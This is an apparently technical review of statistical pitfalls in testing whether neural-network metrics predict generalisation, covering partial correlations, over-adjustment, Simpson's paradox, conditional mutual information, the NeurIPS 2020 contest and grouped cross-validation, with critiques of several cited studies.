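The logarithm works perfectly here because of how the example was built. If the metric and the test loss had been linear functions of the training loss, with the same relative amount of noise, controlling for the logarithm of the training loss would also have produced a false correlation of 0.71. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* controls for the logarithm of parameter count, which assumes that every doubling of a network's size has the same effect on its accuracy. That can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent.

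A flexible regression, which fits a smooth curve of any shape, avoids having to choose. It needs more runs than a straight line, because with few runs the curve will partly follow the noise and may absorb some of the metric's real contribution. The gradient-boosted trees in Naik and colleagues' forecasts are also flexible, and because they divide runs at thresholds, taking the logarithm of the loss makes almost no difference to them. Plotting both sets of residuals against the loss is a useful check on any of these methods. A shared bend like the one in the table means the control hasn't worked, and placebo metrics can show how large a correlation the bend would produce by itself.

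*Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026) fine-tuned pretrained image networks with 18, 50 and 101 layers and counted sudden changes in how well the activations separate the classes. On CIFAR-100, with five runs per architecture, this count had a raw correlation of −0.874 with test accuracy. The partial correlation was −0.687 ($p = 0.007$) controlling for depth as a number, and −0.259 ($p = 0.35$) controlling for architecture as a category. Controlling for depth as a number removes only a linear trend, and a nonlinear trend shared by the count and accuracy explains most of the remaining correlation.

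| Layers | Average count | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.8 | 56.6% |
| 50 | 7.8 | 49.1% |
| 101 | 7.8 | 46.2% |

The count and accuracy both change sharply between 18 and 50 layers and much less, or not at all, between 50 and 101, so a straight line in depth can't fit either pattern. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the partial correlation would still be about −0.59 if the count had no relationship with accuracy among networks of the same architecture. Most of the −0.687 therefore comes from differences between architectures. Jithendrakumar reports controls for both depth and architecture and claims the result only for depth, but controlling for architecture is the better test of whether the count helps predict accuracy once the architecture is known.

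### Controlling for too much

Noise and curvature usually cause the adjustment to remove too little of the loss's influence. The adjustment can also remove too much, which happens when a researcher wants to know whether a property improves generalisation but controls for something that the property itself changes.

Similar gradients across examples, for instance, might improve the test loss only by helping the network fit its training data faster. That would be a real effect, but controlling for training loss would reduce the partial correlation to zero, as it would in the earlier example of small weights. Epidemiologists call this over-adjustment. Comparing runs at the same training loss, as Jiang and colleagues did, can also cause over-adjustment, because matching removes the same differences as regression.

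Over-adjustment can shrink an effect, but it can also exaggerate it or reverse its sign. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulated the effect of education on breast cancer, with smoking as one of the links between them. In the simulation, education raised the risk by 2 percentage points overall. It lowered the risk by reducing smoking, but raised it by more in other ways. Controlling for smoking removed the protective part, and the estimate rose to 13 points. The sign reverses if, for example, a property lowers the test loss by 0.05 through faster fitting and raises it by 0.02 through overfitting. The property lowers the loss by 0.03 overall, but controlling for training loss leaves an apparent increase of 0.02.

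Controlling for a variable can even create a relationship where none exists, if the metric and something else that affects the target both influence that variable. Suppose runs differ in their share of wrong labels and in how easily the networks memorise. Wrong labels raise both the training loss and the test loss. Easy memorisation lowers the training loss but, in this example, doesn't affect the test loss. If two runs have the same training loss, the one that memorises more easily probably has more wrong labels, because otherwise its training loss would be lower. It will therefore tend to have a higher test loss, which makes memorisation look harmful.

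This false relationship can be strong. Suppose the training loss correlates at −0.6 with ease of memorisation and at 0.6 with the share of wrong labels, and the share of wrong labels correlates at 0.8 with the test loss. The raw correlation between ease of memorisation and test loss is zero, but the partial correlation after controlling for training loss is 0.41. Analysing only the runs that reached a given training loss would produce a similar distortion.

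Adjusting for a control can mislead even when the control is measured before the metric. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, describe a case in which one hidden factor affects the control and the predictor, and another affects the control and the outcome. Although the control comes first and neither the predictor nor the outcome affects it, adjusting for it creates a false link between the two. They conclude that telling a good control from a bad one requires some knowledge of what causes what.

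Zoh and colleagues point out that the same correlations, and the same statistical test, fit three situations: the control affects both the predictor and the outcome, the predictor affects the outcome through the control, or the predictor and the control are merely correlated. A partial correlation of zero between the metric and test loss could therefore mean that the metric is a by-product of the loss, or that it measures a property that improves generalisation by lowering the loss.

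This matters much less for prediction. In the gradient example, the adjusted correlation is correctly zero, because the metric adds no information beyond the loss. In the memorisation example, the training loss alone accounts for 23 per cent of the variance in test loss, and adding the metric raises this to 36 per cent, because the metric helps separate runs with clean labels from runs whose networks have memorised wrong ones. The prediction would fail if someone used it to justify making networks worse at memorising, or applied it only to runs with clean labels.

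### When a near-zero result proves little

A partial correlation near zero may only mean that the experiment was too small. Even with 40 runs, the interval for metric A in the earlier example included moderate partial correlations. A researcher who wants to show that a metric adds nothing useful should decide in advance which range of partial correlations is negligible, then check that the whole interval falls within it. If that range is −0.2 to 0.2, this takes about 98 runs even if the estimate is exactly zero.

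Under Jithendrakumar's stricter control, with two columns for architecture, the 15 CIFAR-100 runs gave an adjusted correlation of −0.259, with an interval from about −0.71 to 0.34. These runs therefore don't show whether the count adds information. The 30 CIFAR-10 runs gave 0.042, with an interval from about −0.34 to 0.41, which makes a strong contribution from the count unlikely there.

A metric that closely follows the loss needs far more runs to test, because little of its variation is independent of the loss. Suppose that, at a given loss, raising the metric by one standard deviation changes the target by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the loss and metric together leave an unexplained standard deviation of 0.4. If the correlation between metric and loss is 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.42, and 44 runs give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the correlation between metric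 and loss is 0.98, the same effect produces a partial correlation of only 0.10, and the same chance of detection requires about 800 runs. Cinelli and colleagues similarly note that, in causal estimation, a control that only reduces the variation in the predictor introduces no bias but can make the estimate less precise.

Noise in the metric makes this worse. At a correlation of 0.98 with the loss, only 4 per cent of the metric's variance is independent of the loss. If 3 per cent of its variance is measurement noise, then three quarters of that independent variance is noise, and the partial correlation can't exceed about 0.5 even if the rest predicts the target perfectly.

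Allowing for noise in the loss also raises the number of runs. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated how many observations are needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true partial correlation when the analysis corrects for noise in the control. These are their results for a control closely related to both the predictor and the outcome:

| True partial correlation | Control without noise | Reliability of 0.8 | Reliability of 0.4 |
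|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | Probably tens of thousands |

Few studies have the resources to train thousands of networks. Measuring the loss precisely and choosing runs in which the metric varies widely at a given loss often takes fewer resources. If a study reports the correlation between metric and loss beside the partial correlation, readers can see how much the metric varied independently of the loss.

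## Separating the metric from the training settings

A study needs to control for hyperparameters even if it measures the loss perfectly, because they can affect both the metric and the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a metric that merely reflects the learning rate can predict the generalisation gap even among runs with identical training losses.

Tan and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be by training digit classifiers with six learning rates and six batch sizes. Every network reached 100% training accuracy. The ratio of learning rate to batch size had a Spearman correlation with the generalisation gap of −0.95 for five-layer networks and −0.98 for seven-layer networks. The two metrics under test had correlations of only 0.67 to 0.88, so the settings alone ranked the networks more accurately than either metric did.

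### When the pooled correlation has the wrong sign

The nine networks in this example all have the same training loss.

| Depth | Metric in three runs | Generalisation gap in the same runs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 5, 4 points |
| 4 layers | 4, 5, 6 | 9, 8, 7 points |
| 2 layers | 7, 8, 9 | 12, 11, 10 points |

At each depth, the correlation between metric and gap is −1. Across all nine runs it is 0.80, because shallower networks have both higher metric values and larger gaps. This kind of reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Controlling for the training loss can't expose it here, since the loss doesn't vary. Controlling for depth as a category gives the correct −1, while a linear control for the number of layers gives −0.51. Picking the lowest metric value would work well for choosing a depth, but would select the worst of the 8-layer networks.

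Jiang and colleagues reported an example from networks that read house numbers in photographs. One of their metrics, the product of the layers' spectral norms, had a $\tau$ of −0.56 with the gap. A version rescaled for depth had a $\tau$ of 0.46 across the whole collection. The two versions apparently rank networks of equal depth identically, because their coefficients match to four decimal places for every hyperparameter except depth. The rescaled version's positive value came entirely from depth, since its average $\tau$ was 0.999 when only depth changed and negative when any of the other six hyperparameters changed.

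### Changing one hyperparameter at a time

Jiang and colleagues designed their study to detect this problem, and many later studies have built on it. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, optimiser and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Training every combination on CIFAR-10 gave $3^7$ = 2,187 networks. Five repetitions and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They tested more than 40 metrics.

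The researchers stopped each run when its training loss reached 0.01, according to the paper's main text, though the appendix gives 0.1 as the usual threshold for its fuller results. When they instead stopped after a fixed number of epochs, some networks had fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss could predict generalisation very well by itself. They also left out data augmentation, which alters the training images at random. Augmented networks generalise better but often can't reach a loss of 0.01, so a metric could score well just by distinguishing them from the other networks.

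The matching was not exact, because measuring the loss on all the training data after every update would have taken too long. The researchers instead estimated it from 100 random batches, and the small differences that remained still correlated with the generalisation gap ($\tau = 0.149$).

To stop one hyperparameter from dominating the result, Jiang and colleagues calculated $\tau$ within groups of three networks that differ in a single hyperparameter, then averaged:

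$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{\text{groups}} \tau(\text{networks that differ only in hyperparameter } i) \qquad\quad \Psi = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\psi_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of groups, which is $3^6 = 729$ if every run finishes. The hypothetical depth-only metric, whose $\tau$ was 0.362, has a $\Psi$ of only 0.11, because it does no better than chance when the setting that changes is not depth.

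A high $\Psi$ still doesn't separate the metric from the settings. When only dropout changes within a group, dropout can drive both the metric and the gap, and the resulting correlation raises $\Psi$. Jiang and colleagues also recorded how well conventional wisdom about each hyperparameter, such as that more dropout means a smaller gap, predicts the effect of changing it. These seven values average 0.59, the score a formula would get by combining the settings in the conventional directions. The best internal metric scored 0.516. The appendix prints the batch-size value with the opposite sign, which would lower the formula's score to 0.40, still higher than nearly every metric in the study.

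### Conditional mutual information

Jiang and colleagues' stricter test asks what the metric reveals about the gap once some of the hyperparameters are known. For a pair of networks, let $V_\mu$ record which has the higher metric and $V_g$ which has the larger gap. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one of these that comes from knowing the other. To make it conditional on a set of hyperparameters $S$, researchers sort the networks into $K$ groups that share the same values of those hyperparameters, calculate the mutual information within each group and average:

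$$I(V_\mu; V_g \mid S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{V_\mu,\,V_g} p_k(V_\mu,V_g)\,\log\frac{p_k(V_\mu,V_g)}{p_k(V_\mu)\,p_k(V_g)}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of pairs in group $k$ with the given outcome. Dividing by the uncertainty about the gap, $H(V_g \mid S)$, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric that orders 75 per cent of pairs correctly scores 0.19, and one that orders half correctly scores 0. A metric that orders only 25 per cent correctly also scores 0.19, because reversing its sign would make it order 75 per cent correctly.

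The final score is the lowest value over all sets of at most two hyperparameters:

$$\min_{|S|\le 2}\; \frac{I(V_\mu; V_g \mid S)}{H(V_g \mid S)}$$

The minimum comes from an algorithm for inferring causal diagrams, which removes the link between two quantities if holding at least one set of other variables fixed makes them independent. A metric that depends only on depth can't predict which of several equally deep networks will generalise better, so its minimum is zero. Its average would be above zero, because the metric still scores on every set that leaves depth free to vary.

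| Metric | $\tau$, all networks | $\Psi$ | Information, nothing fixed | Information, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.174 | 0.054 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.103 | 0.024 |
| Gradient variance at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.033 |
| Remaining differences in training loss | 0.149 | 0.147 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.020 | 0.000 |
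| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.219 | 0.036 |
| True gap plus noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.413 | 0.164 |

Sharpness here measures how small a change to the weights, relative to their size, is enough to raise the training error to 10 per cent. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root. The spectral bound is the most informative internal metric when no training settings are fixed, although its sign is the opposite of what theory predicts. Fixing depth alone cuts its score from 0.219 to 0.081.

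A metric that merely reflects three hyperparameters can still pass the test. Jiang and colleagues fixed at most two of the seven hyperparameters at a time to save computation, so at least one of the three is always free to vary. They couldn't fix all seven, because each group would then contain a single network. They also assume that hyperparameters affect generalisation only through some measurable property of the trained network. If so, a formula made of hyperparameters succeeds because it stands in for that property, but the test can't distinguish the formula from the property itself.

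### Average or worst case

A metric can also predict generalisation well on average while failing completely for some changes to the training settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its weakest prediction, so researchers should report the worst case.

The study trained networks on two image datasets, varying the learning rate, width, depth and amount of training data. Each comparison is between two settings that differ in one respect, such as 3 layers against 4. Each setting has 10 seeds, which gives 100 pairs of networks per comparison. The sign-error is the weighted share of these pairs in which the metric predicts the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap, with more weight on pairs whose gaps differ more. If a metric has a sign-error of 0.1 in 95 comparisons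 and 1.0 in another 5, its average is 0.145 and its worst case is 1.0.

Each of the 24 metrics was wrong for every pair in at least one comparison. These complete failures are more likely to be real reversals than chance results. If the two settings' gaps don't overlap, a metric made of random numbers would get all 100 pairs wrong only once in 184,756 comparisons. However, a metric's worst-case error can only rise as researchers add comparisons, and discarding noisy pairs makes complete failures somewhat more likely by chance.

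Dziugaite and colleagues discarded pairs of networks whose generalisation gaps differed by less than the measurement noise, which Jiang and colleagues had not done. Only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons remained, because width hardly affected the gap in such large networks. Averaging over the other 3,672 would mostly measure how well a metric predicts noise.

The worst cases help show where a metric works. Most metrics correctly predicted that more training data narrows the generalisation gap, but some based on the product of the layers' Frobenius norms rose as data was added, mainly in shallow, narrow networks. One sharpness-based metric did well when depth changed from 3 to 4 layers but failed completely from 4 to 5, and nearly all its failures with depth came from one of the two datasets. Dziugaite and colleagues also report the 90th percentile of the sign-error, which is more useful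 than the worst case to a developer who can tolerate occasional failures.

### The 2020 contest

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that ranked its entries by the minimum conditional information. Entrants submitted code that calculates one number from a trained network and its training data. The organisers ran the code on several collections of image classifiers, most of which they kept private, and averaged the scores. To remove the training loss as a confounder, they trained each network until it fitted its data almost perfectly.

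In the contest forum post *explain the baseline behavior*, charlesmartin14 (2020) complained that sharpness, one of the organisers' example metrics, did worse than training accuracy. On the two public collections, with scores multiplied by 100, sharpness averaged 5.46 and training accuracy 7.63. Sharpness scored higher than training accuracy on one collection (10.4 against 7.2) but lower on the other (0.5 against 8.1).

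An organiser replied by citing the depth-only metric to show that Kendall's $\tau$ can be misleading. That explains why the contest didn't use $\tau$, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because training accuracy had won on the contest's own score. In a later, more relevant reply, the organiser conceded that the networks were above 99 per cent training accuracy but not all at exactly 100. With 50,000 training images, 99 per cent allows up to 500 mistakes, which is plenty of variation for a predictor to use.

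The organiser added that accuracy did worse than some of the supplied metrics on the private collections. The post calls it test accuracy, but the context suggests it means training accuracy. The complaint may therefore apply only to the public collections, but it still shows why a contest like this needs training accuracy on its leaderboard.

charlesmartin14 also found that sharpness had rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.82 within six subsets of the collection on which it scored almost zero. If each subset shares several settings, sharpness may work once those settings are fixed and fail when the subsets are mixed. The minimum gives no credit for this, because one of the cases it covers has no settings fixed at all.

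In another thread, *Confusion About Contest Metric*, rjohnson0186 (2020) proposed averaging over sets of hyperparameters, but accepted the organiser's view that a good metric should work for any set. The organiser also doubted that Simpson's paradox could arise, because every hyperparameter value was equally represented. A balanced design keeps the hyperparameters from confounding each other, but the relationship between metric and gap can still reverse, as it does in the nine-network example, which has three runs at each depth.

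### Fractal dimension and the learning rate

Tan and colleagues applied both partial correlations and conditional information to a metric with a theory behind it. The metric describes the path that the weights follow. After a network has converged, training continues for 5,000 steps, and the weights at each step form a cloud of points. Researchers join $n$ of these points with the shortest possible tree of straight lines and measure how its length grows with $n$. If the length grows as $n^m$, the estimated fractal dimension is

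$$\frac{1}{1-m}$$

For points scattered over a flat square, $m$ is 0.5 and the dimension is 2. If $m$ is 0.8, the dimension is 5. Theoretical bounds suggest that a lower dimension should go with a smaller gap. The Euclidean version of the dimension uses the ordinary distance between two sets of weights. The loss-based version uses the absolute difference between their losses on each training example, averaged over all the examples.

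Tan and colleagues used the same 6-by-6 grid of learning rates and batch sizes as an earlier study. They trained networks with five and seven layers on handwritten digits and on California house prices, using 10 seeds for each combination, or 360 runs for each network on each dataset. For each batch size, they used the 60 runs to calculate the partial Spearman correlation between the metric and the generalisation gap, controlling for learning rate.

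| Network and data | Version | Raw correlation | Partial correlations, smallest to largest batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, digits | Euclidean | 0.67 | 0.63, −0.08, 0.17, 0.00, 0.22, 0.08 |
| 5 layers, digits | Loss-based | 0.77 | 0.46, 0.43, 0.37, 0.16, 0.17, 0.10 |
| 7 layers, digits | Euclidean | 0.78 | 0.81, 0.68, 0.29, 0.26, 0.26, 0.19 |
| 7 layers, digits | Loss-based | 0.88 | 0.82, 0.79, 0.69, 0.50, 0.45, 0.30 |
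| 5 layers, housing | Euclidean | 0.71 | 0.10, −0.03, −0.41, −0.31, −0.04, −0.05 |
| 5 layers, housing | Loss-based | 0.78 | 0.06, −0.10, −0.67, −0.65, −0.49, −0.65 |
| 7 layers, housing | Euclidean | 0.45 | 0.48, 0.10, −0.35, 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 |
| 7 layers, housing | Loss-based | 0.67 | 0.37, −0.02, −0.73, −0.18, −0.70, −0.82 |

For the five-layer digit networks, the Euclidean correlation almost survives the control at a batch size of 32 and mostly disappears at larger ones. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the learning rate directly affects the geometry of the path used to compute the metric. More of the correlation remains for the seven-layer networks, especially with the loss-based version of the metric.

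The housing results show the same kind of reversal as the nine-network example. The loss-based version has raw correlations of 0.78 and 0.67, but 10 of its 12 partial correlations are negative, some of them strongly. Tan and colleagues tentatively prefer this version because the learning rate explained away its correlation in fewer cases. That reading counts any significant partial correlation as a success, whatever its sign. On the housing data, eight of the loss-based partial correlations are significant, and seven of those have the opposite sign to the one the theory predicts.

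The averaged $\tau$, written $\Psi$, would not have revealed the weakness in the digit results. For the Euclidean version on the five-layer digit networks, $\Psi$ was 0.73, higher than the ordinary $\tau$ of 0.50. Changing only the learning rate can change both the metric and the generalisation gap, and this counts as good prediction in $\Psi$.

Tan and colleagues then tested whether the metric and the gap were conditionally independent given the learning rate. At each batch size, they calculated the conditional mutual information between the two and compared it with values obtained by shuffling runs that shared the same settings. Such runs differ only in their seeds, so this comparison removes any effect of the learning rate, linear or not. The tests rejected independence at the 5 per cent level in 20 of 24 cases on the housing data, but in only 4 of 24 on the digits.

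The most promising result was significant under only one of the two methods. For the five-layer digit networks at a batch size of 32, the partial correlation was 0.63 and highly significant, but the conditional test gave a p-value of 0.18. The rank regression removes only a straight-line trend in the ranks, so part of the 0.63 may come from a curved relationship with the learning rate. Alternatively, the conditional test may have failed to detect a real link.

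Tan and colleagues take p-values above 0.05 to show that the metric and the gap are conditionally independent, but the evidence is too weak to show this. With 10 seeds at each of six learning rates, even a test based on correlations would miss a true within-setting correlation of 0.3 about 39 per cent of the time. A stronger test, combining all 360 runs and giving each of the 36 settings its own average in both regressions, would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.15.

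That analysis would show whether the metric identifies the better seeds, but it wouldn't help someone choose a learning rate. A test for that purpose includes the learning rate in the baseline and compares predictions from the training settings alone with predictions from the settings plus the metric.

### Matching and restricting the training loss

Stopping all runs at the same training loss equalises their losses, but keeping only runs below a cut-off does not. With a cut-off of 0.1, one run can have a loss of 0.09 and another 0.0009. Similarly, the contest's networks all exceeded 99 per cent training accuracy but still differed enough for accuracy to be informative about generalisation. Researchers who use a cut-off therefore still need to control for the remaining differences in loss.

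Both methods can over-adjust. They also change the mix of hyperparameters, because heavily regularised networks are less likely to reach a low loss. A metric that detects strong dropout well may fall in the ranking only because most of the runs with strong dropout have been excluded. Reporting how many runs remain at each setting would reveal this.

Matching can also reveal unexpected patterns. In Jiang and colleagues' collection, networks that took more steps to reach a loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller generalisation gaps ($\Psi$ = −0.279), although Lyle and colleagues' argument implies that faster learners should generalise better. The relationship was strongest ($\Psi$ = −0.861) when only dropout changed. Dropout slows training and narrows the gap, so it probably accounts for much of the pattern.

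In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test 16 pairs of metrics on collections of well-trained networks. Each pair combines a measure of sharpness with a measure of complexity, such as the weight norm. They predict that if one network is lower than another on both measures, it will have the smaller generalisation gap, and they count how often this fails. Jiang and colleagues had found only moderate success for formulas that merge the two measures into one number, with $\Psi$ of 0.360 and 0.398. Cheng and colleagues report much better results when they keep the two separate, especially if they measure sharpness with larger changes to the weights.

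The failure rate covers only pairs for which both metrics predict that the same member will generalise better. If 60 of 100 pairs qualify and the prediction is wrong for 9 of them, the rate is 15 per cent, but the other 40 pairs remain unranked. The failure rate is therefore more lenient than $\tau$.

Their most robust complexity measure is the overall size of the network's output scores. The loss may again be a confounder, because the measure is used to predict the gap in loss. Doubling every output score doubles the measure and, as in the earlier two-class example, can widen the gap in cross-entropy without changing any answers. Part of the measure's success may therefore come from the network's confidence. Repeating the analysis with the gap in accuracy as the target, and with the training loss in the regression, would help to show whether it does.

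### Changing the network directly

Researchers can avoid some of these statistical problems by deliberately training networks that differ in how well they generalise. Tan and colleagues trained networks to memorise random labels, then trained them on the correct labels. The resulting networks fit the correct training labels but generalised badly. The comparison networks started from ordinary random weights and used the same learning rate and batch size, so neither setting could explain the difference in generalisation.

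If the fractal dimension tracked generalisation, it should have been higher for the networks that generalised badly. Both versions of it were lower for those networks in two architectures, a five-layer digit classifier and a convolutional network, but higher in AlexNet. This is strong evidence against a general rule, but people rarely start training from a network that has memorised random labels, so the metrics could still work on ordinary runs. A stricter experiment would also match training loss, because networks with equal training accuracy can have different losses.

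Another approach is to make a small change to training that hardly affects performance and see whether the metric moves. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many metrics fail this check. Changing the learning rate slightly, or switching between variants of the same optimiser, can reverse whether the path norm rises or falls as the training set grows. They also describe a metric that is less sensitive to hyperparameters than most but doesn't reflect differences in how complex the data are. Stability under small changes is therefore not enough to validate a metric, since a constant would also be stable.

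The cleanest way to separate a metric from the training settings is to change the weights without changing what the network does. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In a simple ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and constant terms by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output the same. If both layers start with a Frobenius norm of 10, the overall weight norm rises from 14 to 100. The path norm, each layer's effective rank and the product of the layers' spectral norms stay the same.

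Since the test loss can't have changed, the weight norm by itself doesn't determine generalisation. Dziugaite and colleagues make the same point with a linear classifier. Its expected error has an upper bound proportional to the size of the learned weights, and the bound may track the real error across classifiers trained in the usual way. But doubling a classifier's weights after training doubles the bound without changing any of its predictions.

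This kind of test rules out a direct causal role for the metric, but the metric may still be a useful predictor because ordinary training doesn't rescale layers arbitrarily. Cheng and colleagues found that the weight norm can still work well for networks trained with weight decay. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, so among the rescaled versions of a network it favours the one with the smallest norm. In the example, that is the original network, with a norm of 14.

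## Testing added value on unseen runs

Partial correlations and conditional information describe only the runs a researcher already has, but a useful predictor must work on new runs. The most direct test is therefore to forecast runs that were not used to fit the forecasting model.

### Two forecasts of the same runs

The researcher divides the runs into, say, five folds and sets one aside. On the other four, they fit one model that predicts the target from the baseline and another that predicts it from the baseline and the metric. Both models then predict the runs in the remaining fold. Once each fold has taken its turn, every run has two predictions from models that never used it. If the average errors are $E_B$ for the baseline and $E_{B+M}$ for the larger model,

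$$\text{improvement} = \frac{E_B - E_{B+M}}{E_B}$$

If the average error falls from 0.050 to 0.046, it has improved by 8 per cent. Many studies instead report the out-of-sample $R^2$, which compares the model's squared errors with those from always guessing the average target of the fitting runs. It is negative if the model does worse than that guess.

Adding a useless metric cannot lower $R^2$ on the runs used for fitting, but it can on unseen runs, because estimating an extra coefficient from limited data adds error. In the earlier example of 40 runs, the partial correlation was 0.13 for metric A and 0.60 for metric B. If the data are normally distributed and each model is fitted to 32 runs, adding metric A would on average increase the squared error on unseen runs by about 2 per cent, while adding metric B would reduce it by about 34 per cent.

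Any data-dependent choice, such as the layer or the epoch, has to be based on the fitting runs alone, because otherwise the metric is chosen partly using the test runs.

### Keeping related runs together

Random splitting works badly when some runs are near-copies of others. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) measured the effect on phone-sensor data used to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting. With recordings from two people, the error rate was 2 per cent under random splits and 27 per cent when the classifier learned from one person and predicted the other. With 30 people, random splits still gave about 2 per cent, while splitting by person, which keeps each person's recordings together, gave 7 to 9 per cent. In simulations, splitting by person gave estimates much closer to the true error on new people.

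The same problem can arise with seeds. Suppose, adapting an example from Saeb and colleagues, that four hyperparameter settings produce weight norms of about 20, 40, 60 and 100, with ten seeds each, and only the settings at 40 and 100 generalise well. A flexible model fitted to nine seeds from a setting can match the tenth to them by its weight norm and correctly predict every time whether it generalises well. A model that predicts the result for a new setting from a cut-off in the weight norm would be right about half the time.

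Random splitting inflates the baseline's performance too, so some of the distortion may cancel when comparing the two models. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) uses image networks to predict activity in the visual cortex. For one participant, keeping stimuli from the same scanning block together when splitting the data lowered the correlations by about 0.05. But when trained networks were compared with one kind of untrained network, the same side won in every seed under both ways of splitting. Relying on this cancellation would be risky when testing a metric, because the metric gives the larger model an extra way to identify a setting.

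What to leave out depends on the claim. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) splits its results in two ways: leaving out configurations tests predictions for new configurations of familiar tasks, and leaving out tasks tests predictions for unfamiliar ones. For an internal metric, the choices look like this:

| Left out together | What an improvement would support |
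|---|---|
| Some seeds from every setting | The metric helps to predict new seeds of settings already tried |
| All seeds of a setting | It helps to predict new settings |
| All runs on a dataset | It helps to predict runs on new data |
| All runs of an architecture | It helps to predict runs of new architectures |

If researchers save several checkpoints per run, they have to keep all of a run's checkpoints on the same side of the train-test split, unless the claim is about later checkpoints of a run already used to fit the model.

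Leaving out whole groups can make the task harder than intended. If one fold contains every run with the highest learning rate, the models have to extrapolate beyond the learning rates they were fitted on. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, warn that this can overstate the error for predictions within the fitted range. For predicting new data, they still found grouped splitting more appropriate than random splitting in nearly all their tests. A researcher who only needs predictions within the fitted range can build folds that each contain all the runs from several settings across that range.

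### Gradient and weight signals in 23,788 runs

Naik and colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The architectures were ResNet-18, a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, which consists of fully connected layers. Runs lasted at most 15 epochs and varied in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and whether they used batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. After 1, 2, 3 and 5 epochs, they forecast each run's final test accuracy.

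Forecasts that used every available predictor were very accurate on the fifth of configurations that the researchers had set aside before developing any models. $R^2$ was between 0.84 and 0.97 after one epoch and between 0.92 and 0.99 after five. The researchers deliberately chose many configurations near the boundary between success and failure, so some unseen configurations probably had close neighbours among the runs used to fit the models. This may have made the unseen configurations easier to predict than usual.

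To test the internal signals separately, Naik and colleagues fitted a baseline model to the training loss and training accuracy at each of the first five epochs. A larger model added the gradient signal-to-noise ratio and the growth of the weight norm since the start of training. They calculated the ratio slightly differently from the definition given earlier. For each weight in a random sample, they divided the absolute mean of its gradient across batches by the standard deviation, then averaged over the sample. They compared the two models on ten random splits of the remaining 80 per cent of configurations, leaving out a quarter each time.

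| Architecture and dataset | Gain in $R^2$ on left-out runs | Published 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0602 | 0.0518 to 0.0685 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.0332 | 0.0272 to 0.0392 |
| Multilayer perceptron, CIFAR-10 | 0.0096 | 0.0076 to 0.0115 |
| ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0298 | 0.0195 to 0.0400 |
| Small convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0115 | 0.0043 to 0.0187 |
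| Multilayer perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0046 | 0.0019 to 0.0073 |

The largest gain is useful. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average error in predicted accuracy fell by 2.62 percentage points, or roughly a third.

The published intervals are probably too narrow. The ten splits reuse the same runs, so their results are not independent, and the researchers widen the intervals with a standard adjustment known as the Nadeau–Bengio correction. As their appendix prints it, the correction multiplies the ordinary standard error by

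$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}} = \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 1.15$$

The usual version of the formula also multiplies the fraction by the number of splits, which gives $\sqrt{1 + 10/3}$, or about 2.08. If the intervals were calculated with the formula as printed, they should be about 1.8 times as wide. The intervals for the two smaller architectures on Fashion-MNIST would then include zero, and those for the other four gains would still exclude it.

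A bigger problem is that neither model includes the validation loss, which is usually harder to improve on than the training loss, or the hyperparameters, which the internal signals partly encode. For example, each step of ordinary gradient descent with weight decay shrinks the weights by a factor of one minus the learning rate times the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01, this shrinkage alone would reduce the weight norm by about a third over one epoch of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 (391 steps). Batch size also affects the gradient ratio. Where gradients have a clear average direction, quadrupling the batch size halves the noise and so roughly doubles the ratio.

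*Meta Models* (2026) provides some evidence that this happens in practice. Its model predicts the weight norm and gradient norm of a run from the configuration and the amount of training completed, without using the run's weights or loss curve. On two unseen runs, it reproduced the rise and later fall of the weight norm and the early fall of the gradient norm.

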